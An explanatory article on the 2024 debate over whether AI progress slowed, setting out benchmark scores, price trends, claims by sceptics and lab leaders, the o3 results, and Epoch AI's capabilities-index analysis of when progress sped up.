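# Did AI progress slow in 2024? The evidence on model capability, killer applications and the market bubble

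## What did people mean when they said AI was slowing down in 2024?

In 2024 a dispute broke out over whether progress in artificial intelligence had slowed. It mainly concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Critics said that the best models had barely improved since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, that nobody had found a use for them that would repay their cost, and that investors were inflating a bubble. People at the leading AI companies mostly replied that progress was as fast as before or faster. The debate took place in newsletters, podcasts, bank research and the press, and it peaked in November.

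A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. MMLU, for example, consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects.

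The industry's confidence rested on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as model size, data and compute grow. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that more data and compute improved models by predictable amounts, and OpenAI coined the name "scaling laws" in 2020, as Time recounted in November 2024. The formulas include diminishing returns. If error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, to take an illustrative figure, then ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. The formulas cover errors in predicting text, not how much more useful a model becomes as those errors fall, and much of the 2024 dispute was about how the two are related.

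### Why GPT-4 became the yardstick

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's final error on a body of code by extrapolating from models that used 10,000 times less compute. That made the next large improvement look like a matter of engineering and money. GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors, as OpenAI admitted and Guzman (2023) reported the same day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*.

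Rivals then caught up with GPT-4, but for a long stretch none clearly surpassed it. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's methods, counted five to seven models on a par with GPT-4 by April 2024, none of them decisively better. In November, the Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) described the major labs as still struggling to release a model that outperformed GPT-4.

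The wait for a successor to GPT-4 was less unusual than it felt. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, told Time that GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times the compute. Another hundredfold increase would have required up to a million specialised chips, called GPUs, more than any computing cluster had at the time.

### Three claims that came bundled together

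Marcus linked the technology's progress to the market from the start. In the April essay he wrote that OpenAI's $86 billion valuation could come to look like "a WeWork moment for AI", after the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed in 2019. (By June 2026 investors were awaiting OpenAI's stock-market flotation.) In November he argued in *CONFIRMED* that valuations assumed scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task, but that the gains from scaling were running out. All the companies would therefore end up with much the same product, price wars would hold revenue down, and the bubble might burst quickly. Morrow's *AI is hitting a wall*, a CNN analysis that autumn, also discussed the technical wall alongside the market's hype.

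The argument is coherent, but each of its claims could be false independently of the others. Whether capability has stalled depends on what the best models can do. Whether there is a killer application, a use valuable enough to justify the cost of the underlying technology, depends on what people do with the models they have. Whether there is a bubble depends on what investors have paid compared with what they can reasonably expect to earn. In 2024, serious people held each of these claims while rejecting at least one of the others.

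One claim was that model capabilities were stalling. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said in early November 2024 that models were reaching a common ceiling, yet their firm kept betting heavily on AI startups, according to an Observer article reposted by Climateer Invest (2024). A year later, in a16z's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), they argued that AI was not a bubble despite the huge spending. These positions are compatible, because people can find more uses for a technology even after it stops improving. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, December 2024) makes the comparison with the web, whose underlying technology had mostly settled by the mid-1990s but whose applications took another one to two decades to realise its potential.

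Investors could also see no killer application without believing that model progress was slowing or that the market was in a bubble. That summer Goldman Sachs interviewed Sung Cho and Brook Dane, two portfolio managers in its asset management arm, after they had met executives from 20 technology companies. Cho saw "some cool applications" but no killer application that was consuming a lot of capacity. But Dane saw "incredible improvements" in the models and was growing more confident that the technology cycle was real. He added that if AI ended up doing only coding and customer service, then "we're massively overspending on this."

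The railways are the standard example of a bubble in a technology that works. They kept improving and had obvious uses, but a great many of their investors lost money. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, used this history in the firm's *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), which called the AI build-out a speculative frenzy and also predicted that AI would create a huge amount of economic value. The agenda for his podcast appearance that August, 20VC's *Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024), included whether a person could believe both that AI would change the world and that capital expenditure was too high, as Cahn clearly did.

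### The sequence of events

- **14 March 2023.** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **April 2024.** Marcus publishes the first of the two essays, arguing that returns have begun to diminish.
- **June and July 2024.** Investors' doubts become public. Cahn's essay appears in the week Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, becomes the world's most valuable company. A research report from Goldman Sachs then observes that about $1 trillion of planned spending has "little to show for it so far". Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research and a sceptic in that report, was still asking in June 2026 when the bet would pay off, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’*.
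- **6 August 2024.** With technology shares selling off, Fortune (2024) reports that even Dan Ives, an analyst bullish on AI stocks, thinks companies must now deliver on their talk about generative AI.
- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI releases o1-preview, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI (2024) calls it "a new level of AI capability".
- **November 2024.** Within about a week The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg report that unreleased models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disappointed their makers.
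- **20 December 2024.** ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, has scored 75.7% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general model that year, had scored 5%. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one in this test.

Investors began to worry about spending in June, months before anyone inside the labs conceded a problem with pretraining. The November reports therefore cannot have caused that worry, though they added a second argument for it.

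### Who said what, and what each stood to gain

Marcus had the longest record among the sceptics, having declared in a March 2022 article that "deep learning is hitting a wall". He had no AI lab to finance, but he had staked his reputation and several books on being right. After the November reports, Time quoted him as conceding that there had been some progress since that article, but saying, "Now it seems like we are stuck." His position has hardly changed since. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he told Fortune (2025) that it was "underwhelming" and "not the quantum leap" that many people had been led to expect.

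Ilya Sutskever's view carried more weight because he had co-founded OpenAI and been among the earliest champions of scaling. He told Hu and Tong that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". His claim was narrower than Marcus's because it concerned one stage of training, and he added that scaling "the right thing" now mattered more than ever. He had also just founded Safe Superintelligence, which had less money and compute than its rivals, and Time noted that a breakdown of scaling would conveniently reduce that disadvantage.

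Andreessen said the leading models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". His firm, a16z, had helped invest billions in labs including OpenAI and xAI, so the statement was partly against its interest. But the firm also backs startups that buy access to models, so it has something to gain when half a dozen suppliers are level and must compete on price. By April 2026 his tone had changed, and in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) he discusses breakthroughs in reasoning, coding agents and self-improvement.

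OpenAI and Anthropic disputed the claims of a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall" on 14 November. The Star's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP report from the following week, noted that OpenAI had recently raised $6.6 billion to fund further advances. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told Time that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a San Francisco summit that month that he saw no barrier ahead, according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. He had also acknowledged the stakes for Anthropic, saying that if it could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* mentioned the fundraising but still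 gave Anthropic some credit, because many of its safety-minded staff would probably welcome a slowdown and would admit to one.

Amodei was also less certain than the company had been in its statement. He called the case for continued scaling "nothing but inductive inference", and *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes him conceding that progress "could stop at any time".

These statements conflict less than the headlines suggested. Sutskever was talking about pretraining, and Altman about progress by any method. Anthropic's statement about scaling laws could be true even if each new model impressed users less, because the laws themselves describe diminishing returns. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to the labs, said at the same summit that "we've hit a wall on pre-training" but "we haven't hit a wall on progress in AI".

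Narayanan and colleagues thought it was premature to declare scaling dead and equally unwise to trust the people who had promised it would continue. They argued that insiders' knowledge of unreleased models puts them at most a few months ahead of the public, which is little help in a three-year forecast, and that insiders have a record of saying what suits them commercially. Sutskever, for example, had reason to talk up scaling while raising money for OpenAI and to talk it down afterwards.

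The point about incentives is hard to dispute, though the one about information is weaker here. A few months' advance knowledge helps little in forecasting 2027, but it helps a lot in judging whether progress had stalled in November 2024. Altman's post came 36 days before OpenAI unveiled o3, and he very probably knew roughly what was coming.

### Why careful people could disagree about the same year

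Progress in AI has no natural unit. In April 2024 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes widely on AI, claimed that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus checked the study behind the claim and found that it instead measured the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which was halving about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Marcus was right about the study, but getting the same performance from half the compute is also progress, at least for the people paying for it.

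Marcus's own evidence shows how much the apparent pace of progress depends on how it is measured. He plotted MMLU scores and found huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then very little improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. As he acknowledged, a score in the eighties has little room to rise on a test with a maximum of 100. So he tried a second measure, the New York Times word puzzle Connections, where models were still far from the top, and saw the same flattening. This was a fair check, but it didn't account for the different lengths of time between models. GPT-4 Turbo was an update to an existing model after 13 months, while the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 33 months and a hundredfold increase in compute, so the last step would have looked small even if progress had been steady.

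The choice of task mattered even more once reasoning models arrived. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 13% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while its new reasoning model scored 83%. OpenAI also said in the announcement that GPT-4o would remain more capable for many common uses in the near term. Narayanan and colleagues noted that, on other exams, the reasoning model improved a lot in physics, less in biology and hardly at all in English. A mathematician and a copywriter who tried it that autumn could reasonably have reached opposite conclusions about how much it had improved.

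Whether AI seemed to be slowing down also depended on which models people followed. Anthropic updated its mid-sized model, Sonnet, twice in 2024 until it surpassed the company's largest, Opus, which received no update. People who followed the biggest models therefore saw a stall, even though the best available models were steadily improving. Jack Clark, who is not a neutral party because he co-founded Anthropic, addressed the talk of a wall in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced that December. He thought it was true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but false in a larger sense, because developers could now also scale the compute a model uses while answering.

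High expectations also contributed to the sense of a slowdown. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Sevilla suspected that some of the reported disappointment came from staff who had expected the next model to be able to write a PhD thesis. Those staff could be disappointed even by a model that was better than all earlier ones.

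## What did the models released between GPT-4 and the end of 2024 add?

Five companies released about a dozen notable models between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, though OpenAI did not release GPT-5. On MMLU, the exam-style test that people quoted most in 2023, the new models improved on GPT-4 by about five percentage points. On harder tests of science and programming, the best scores roughly doubled.

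Besides MMLU, three benchmarks recur in the developers' announcements. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts from other fields get wrong even after half an hour with full internet access. MATH consists of competition problems for school students. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults reported in open-source Python software. The model must edit the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see.

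| Model | Date | MMLU (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MATH (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 86.4 | 35.7 | 52.9 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 83.7 | – | 53.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 86.8 | 50.4 | 60.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (updated) | Apr 2024 | 86.5 | 48.0 | 72.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.7 | 53.6 | 76.6 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 88.7 | 59.4 | 71.1 | 33.4 |
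| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 73.8 | – |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 90.8 | 73.3 | 85.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Oct 2024 | 88.7 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 49.0 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 91.8 | 75.7 | 96.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | – | 57 | – | – |
| o3 (announced only) | Dec 2024 | – | 87.7 | – | 71.7 |

Most of these figures come from the comparison tables in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which the company extended twice during 2024. Those for the two o1 models come from OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024). Gaps of a few points between rows mean little, because developers test in different ways. GPT-4, for example, scored 52.9% on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt and 42.5% with none. OpenAI published a MATH score of 76.6% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 60.3% that September, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

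### A year of catching up

GPT-4's big improvement over GPT-3.5 set expectations for the models that followed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and could also answer questions about images. Yet in blind comparisons, people preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on only 70.2% of prompts.

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023. Its main attraction was that it could take in about 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) at once. It scored 84.3% on a set of questions about short stories, and Claude 3 Opus later scored 90.5% on the same set. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra followed in December, scoring slightly below GPT-4 on MMLU and matching it on MATH. So nine months after GPT-4, one of the best-resourced labs in the world had produced a model about as good.

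In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which it described as more capable and cheaper than GPT-4. McKay (2023) reported in *The 7 Biggest Announcements for Developers from OpenAI's DevDay 2023* that the new model accepted prompts equivalent to 300 pages of text and cost a third as much as GPT-4 for input and half as much for output.

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, looked like the first model clearly ahead of GPT-4 because Anthropic's table compared it with the original GPT-4, by then a year old. Opus beat that version by 15 points on GPQA and by 18 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. Against the Turbo version that OpenAI released the following month, Opus was 2.4 points ahead on GPQA, which is about five questions, and 12.5 points behind on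 MATH.

In April 2024, it was accurate to say that no rival had decisively passed OpenAI, but less accurate to say that nothing had passed GPT-4. The updated GPT-4 Turbo beat the original GPT-4 by 12 points on GPQA and by at least 20 on MATH, though it had nearly the same name and the two were level on MMLU.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-4o, came 14 months after GPT-4 and did little to change the impression of a standstill. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) describes it as matching GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, at half the price and twice the speed. Its new capabilities were mostly in speech and vision, so people who typed questions in English mainly got a faster and cheaper model.

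### Why MMLU looked flat

GPT-4 left only 13.6 points to gain on MMLU, and some of those were probably out of reach because benchmarks contain faulty questions. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that one review found 2% of the mathematics questions in MMLU to be invalid, and 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when top models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them, and MMLU was already close to saturated when GPT-4 came out.

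GPQA left far more room for improvement. Its questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-4's 35.7% was not much better. By October 2024 the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.0%, within the 60–80% range that Anthropic gives for experts in the relevant field. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the same questions and found that o1 beat them, but said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

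Programming results improved just as quickly. Anthropic's best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.2% to 49.0% between the March and October releases, without a larger model or the long chains of reasoning that OpenAI's reasoning models produce. In June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already overtaken Opus on nearly every published test at a fifth of the price. The October upgrade could also operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It completed only 14.9% of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark, or 22% when allowed more steps, while people completed 72%. The AI Index's 2026 edition puts the best later score at 66.3%.

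MATH also saturated during 2024. By September OpenAI considered it no longer useful for telling frontier models apart and switched to the AIME, a harder American competition for strong high-school students. The AIME scores give the sceptics more support, because conventional chat models made little headway on difficult mathematics. Claude 3 Opus got 7.9% of the problems right, GPT-4o 9.3% and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.0%. Nearly all of the year's gain came from reasoning models, with o1 scoring 74.4%. Those gains did not necessarily extend far beyond mathematics and code. Even in OpenAI's own comparisons, people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks.

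Anthropic left o1 out of its October tables on the grounds that a model that computes at length before answering isn't comparable with ordinary models. Leaving it out was reasonable for readers choosing a product on cost or speed, but it makes less sense for judging whether AI was progressing, since users could get o1-preview's answers whatever method produced them.

Harder tests replaced the saturated ones. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports a top score of 8.8% on one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. By June 2026 the top score had risen to 55%, according to Epoch AI's *o1*, a page comparing that model with its successors.

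### The large models that did not come

The case for a stall rested on model size as well as MMLU. The labs had been expected to follow GPT-4 with a much bigger model, but by late 2024 they had not. Anthropic said in June that it would update Opus, its largest model, later that year. According to Time, Amodei declined in November to give a date, and no new Opus appeared until Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Google had updated Gemini Pro, its smaller model, in February 2024 but had not updated Gemini Ultra. OpenAI staff reportedly called o1-preview "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggested that it was about the same size as GPT-4.

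This is a respectable argument when combined with the year of parity and the AIME scores. All three leading labs had an obvious commercial reason to release a larger and better model, and none had done so. A later section discusses the reports about OpenAI's Orion, which bear on whether the labs had tried and been disappointed. The published scores alone support the sceptics on two points. Until about June 2024, the best models were only modestly better than GPT-4 at text, and the improvement after that did not come from visibly larger models.

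These models' results do not support the broader claim that capabilities had stopped improving. By the time the argument peaked in November, public results showed that GPQA scores had doubled since GPT-4 and that Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified score had more than doubled since March.

### The price of GPT-4's abilities

A chart of top scores also doesn't show how much it costs to reach them. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a given benchmark. It lists the original GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens, which blends the list prices for input and output at a ratio of three input tokens to one output token. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* gives those list prices as $30 per million tokens for input and $60 for output.

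How far the price of "GPT-4-level" output fell depends heavily on the test. Matching GPT-4 on MMLU cost $15 with GPT-4 Turbo, then $7.50 with GPT-4o, and by the end of 2024 $2.19 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was 17 times cheaper than GPT-4. On GPQA, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model from December 2024, scored 53% to GPT-4's 33% in Epoch AI's data and cost 12 cents, about 300 times less than GPT-4. MMLU depends more on broad factual knowledge, which small models have less room to store, and this probably explains much of the difference.

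Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA fell 40-fold per year. Across all the benchmarks and performance thresholds Epoch studied, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, though it cautions that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. A separate analysis, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, used 19 unusual machine-learning tasks that developers were unlikely to have trained for. The cost of matching GPT-4's June 2023 score on these tasks fell from about 60 cents per task to about a seventh of a cent. The fall in prices therefore did not come only from small models trained for well-known benchmarks.

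Small models were improving quickly too. The smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. The price of using a model that scored that well fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, according to Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025). GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released two months after GPT-4o, matched the full model on a 500-question version of MATH at about a thirtieth of GPT-4o's launch price.

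Prices rose, however, for the most capable models. According to the 2025 AI Index, o1 cost nearly six times as much as GPT-4o and was 30 times slower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found, in a large set of benchmark prices, that a fixed level of performance became cheaper very quickly, while much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models. Some of the apparent improvement in AI in autumn 2024 came from spending more per answer.

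### Rivals draw level

Andreessen's remark about a common ceiling had a factual basis, because the leading models did become more alike. The usual evidence is Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Stanford HAI reports that the rating gap between the first and tenth models shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% over the year to early 2025, and the gap between the top two from 4.9% to 0.7%.

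A gap expressed as a percentage of an Elo rating is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The top model was rated roughly 1,250 at the time of the first gap and 1,360 at the time of the second, so it would beat the tenth-ranked model in about 68% of votes at first and about 60% later. Users therefore often preferred the tenth-ranked model's answer even before the gap narrowed.

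The followers improved faster than the leaders, but the leaders also improved a good deal. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 was rated 80 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 151 points above GPT-4. By users' votes, the updates after GPT-4 added up to nearly twice the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. This comparison is only suggestive, because Arena votes reward style as well as substance and the 2026 AI Index cites research suggesting that developers partly tune their models to the platform. Still, it counts against the idea that ordinary users had nothing new to notice.

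Much of the catching up came from open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify because their developers publish the parameters. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored within a few points of GPT-4o on MMLU, GPQA and MATH. The best closed model led the best open one on Arena by about 8% in January 2024, but by only 0.5% in August. The lead had widened again to 3.3% by March 2026, according to the later AI Index.

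The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, on 26 December 2024. Epoch AI lists its GPQA score as 57%, slightly above that of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its price as 48 cents per million tokens, compared with $6 for Sonnet. 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* noted that DeepSeek said it spent $5.5 million on training the model, while OpenAI reportedly spent $100 million on GPT-4. The AI Index found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on MMLU shrank from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the gap shrank only from 13.5 points to 8.1. The MMLU result exaggerates how much Chinese models caught up, because the leading models had little room left to improve on that test.

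### Speech, images and long documents

Text benchmarks do not capture several of the additions made in 2024. With GPT-4, ChatGPT's voice mode used one model to transcribe the speech, GPT-4 to write a reply and a third model to read it aloud. The average delay was 5.4 seconds, and GPT-4 received no information about tone of voice or background sound. GPT-4o processed audio directly and could respond in about a third of a second, close to the pace of human conversation. OpenAI also made GPT-4o available to free users, so many people first used a GPT-4-class model more than a year after GPT-4 was released.

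Models improved at interpreting images too. On MMMU, the best scores rose from 59.4% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus to 70.4% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78.2% for o1.

The maximum input length grew more. Claude 3 accepted 200,000 tokens, and Opus could take a million on request, comparable to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Anthropic introduces Claude 3, a new trio of multimodal models*. To test whether its models could use all that text, Anthropic hid a sentence among documents and asked about it. With 200,000 tokens to search, Claude 2.1 found the sentence 92.7% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 98.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 99.7%. Finding one planted sentence is much easier than reasoning about a whole contract or codebase, so near-perfect scores on this test are only limited evidence of how well the models handled long inputs. But a lawyer could at least give the model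 an entire 300-page file, which the original GPT-4 did not allow.

### o3 and the dispute over its scores

OpenAI announced o3 a few days after the full o1 became available to developers. Besides the 87.5% on ARC-AGI's puzzles, the company reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.9% for o1. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians, o3 scored about 25%, while no earlier model had exceeded 2%. Willison, who took notes during the announcement, recorded 87.7% on GPQA and 96.7% on the AIME.

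These results account for much of what people now remember as the progress of 2024. The AI Index reports that SWE-bench scores rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, but the 2024 score is from o3, which only a small group of testers could use that year. The best score in the table among models that customers could buy was 49.0%.

Critics also complained about how OpenAI had obtained the results. ARC Prize disclosed alongside the score that OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. This is allowed, but it makes comparison with models that weren't trained on them less fair. The 87.5% score also used a great deal of extra compute. The FrontierMath result drew more criticism, because it emerged after the announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which it had not initially acknowledged. 80,000 Hours added a note accepting that this left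 room for scepticism, but still considered o3 a significant advance because it had improved on so many tests at once. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved only about 10% of the FrontierMath problems when Epoch AI tested it.

The funding and, even more so, the later test are good reasons to discount the 25% score. Neither affects o3's lead over o1 of 12 points on GPQA and 23 points on SWE-bench Verified. It is hard to explain gains that large by favourable test conditions alone.

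Later models have passed o3 on both ARC-AGI and SWE-bench Verified. In Epoch AI's comparison of o1 with its successors, the best score on the original ARC-AGI was 99% by June 2026, compared with 31% for o1. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified by November 2025, according to Anthropic.

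## Do capability measurements show a slowdown or a speed-up?

The same models can appear to stagnate on one benchmark and improve quickly on another, as MMLU and GPQA showed. Two research groups have tried to get round this problem. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, estimates how long a task each model can complete. On both measures, the best models gained little in the year after GPT-4 and a great deal between April and December 2024. The later rise is well established, but the flat year before it is less certain because the scores of older models have wide margins of error.

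### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index relies on item-response theory, a statistical method familiar from standardised school tests, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. In Epoch's version the models are the pupils and the benchmarks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how steeply scores rise as models' ability passes that difficulty. The formula linking them is:

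probability correct = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50% on it.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 115, a hard test has one of 130, and both have a discrimination of 0.2. A model with an ability of 126 is 11 points above the easy test, so its expected score there is σ(0.2 × 11) = σ(2.2), or 90%. It is 4 points below the hard test, so its expected score there is σ(0.2 × −4) = σ(−0.8), or 31%. The tests are invented, but the abilities in the table are roughly those of GPT-4, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

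| Test | θ = 126 | θ = 130 | θ = 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = 115) | 90% | 95% | 99.6% |
| Hard (b = 130) | 31% | 50% | 92% |

Scores on the easy test have little room to rise, as happened with MMLU. The index accounts for this because its formula has test scores level off near the maximum.

Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the actual scores, adjusting them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Two models with no benchmarks in common still get comparable scores, provided that other models have been tested on benchmarks from both sets. A model normally needs results on at least four benchmarks to enter the index.

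The scale is arbitrary, since adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes it by setting the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, about 1.22 in the example above. A ten-point gain therefore means the same proportional increase in those odds wherever the model started, but the index doesn't measure how much more useful the model has become.

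### A flat year and a steep one

In Epoch's table of models released up to December 2025, GPT-4 scores 125.8 (March 2023), the updated GPT-4 Turbo 127.3 (April 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 (June 2024) and o1 142.3 (December 2024). Scores rose about 1.5 points in the 13 months to April 2024 and about 15 points in the next eight months. Marcus published the essay on diminishing returns in April 2024, at the end of the period of slowest growth in the data.

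Reasoning models account for only part of the steep rise. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, scored 134.1 that October. That was a gain of almost 7 points over GPT-4 Turbo in six and a half months, compared with a gain of 1.5 points in the previous 13 months.

The flat year is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide. GPT-4's runs from 114.6 to 132.7 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 116.7 to 129.5. GPT-4 Turbo was a large improvement if GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of its interval, but slightly worse if it was near the top. The gain is probably less uncertain than these extremes suggest, because the two models took many of the same tests and their errors partly cancel out when their scores are compared. Even so, the index is not precise enough to show that progress nearly stopped after GPT-4, or even that GPT-4 Turbo was better.

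The 1.5-point gain depends on which version of GPT-4 is the baseline. OpenAI updated the model in June 2023, and Epoch scores that version at 121.9, four points lower than the original. Measured from the June version, GPT-4 Turbo gained 5.4 points in ten months, which is an ordinary rate of progress. Either version could be the baseline, so the 1.5 points are weak evidence of a stall.

The rise to o1 does not have this weakness, because the bottom of o1's interval, 139.9, is 7 points above the top of GPT-4's. The best model at the end of 2024 was clearly well ahead of the best model at the start, whatever happened in 2023.

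### When did the pace change?

Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record on the index since December 2021. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet, and 8 April 2024 fitted the scores best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

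Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch applied standard penalties for the extra parameters. The two-line model still scored better, and it did so again in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets under the milder penalty and about 80% under the stricter one. The speed-up is therefore fairly secure, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate. Its date is uncertain, with an interval running from 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, to 19 August 2024.

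Epoch noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. But the best-fitting date is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and even the end of the interval is more than three weeks before that release. One likely reason is that the analysis required the two lines to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden jump in September and could only approximate one by starting the steeper line earlier.

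The other reason is that the dataset dates Gemini 1.5 Pro's high score too early. It shows the model setting a record of 132.3 in May 2024, which makes progress look very fast in the weeks after April. Epoch AI later scored two versions of the model separately, giving the May version 127.2 and a September version 132.7. With that correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet holds the record for summer 2024 at 130, and the best-fitting break would probably come later.

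Even given both problems, reasoning models do not explain all of the acceleration, because the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain was real and did not depend on them. Most plausibly, conventional models began improving faster around the middle of 2024, and reasoning models then added a jump.

### Eight curves and four measures

The two-line analysis did not include a smooth curve, which could also have looked like a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) revisited the question by comparing eight possible trends. One was a straight line, meaning steady progress, and another was a line that could bend once. A third had two lines that did not have to meet, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

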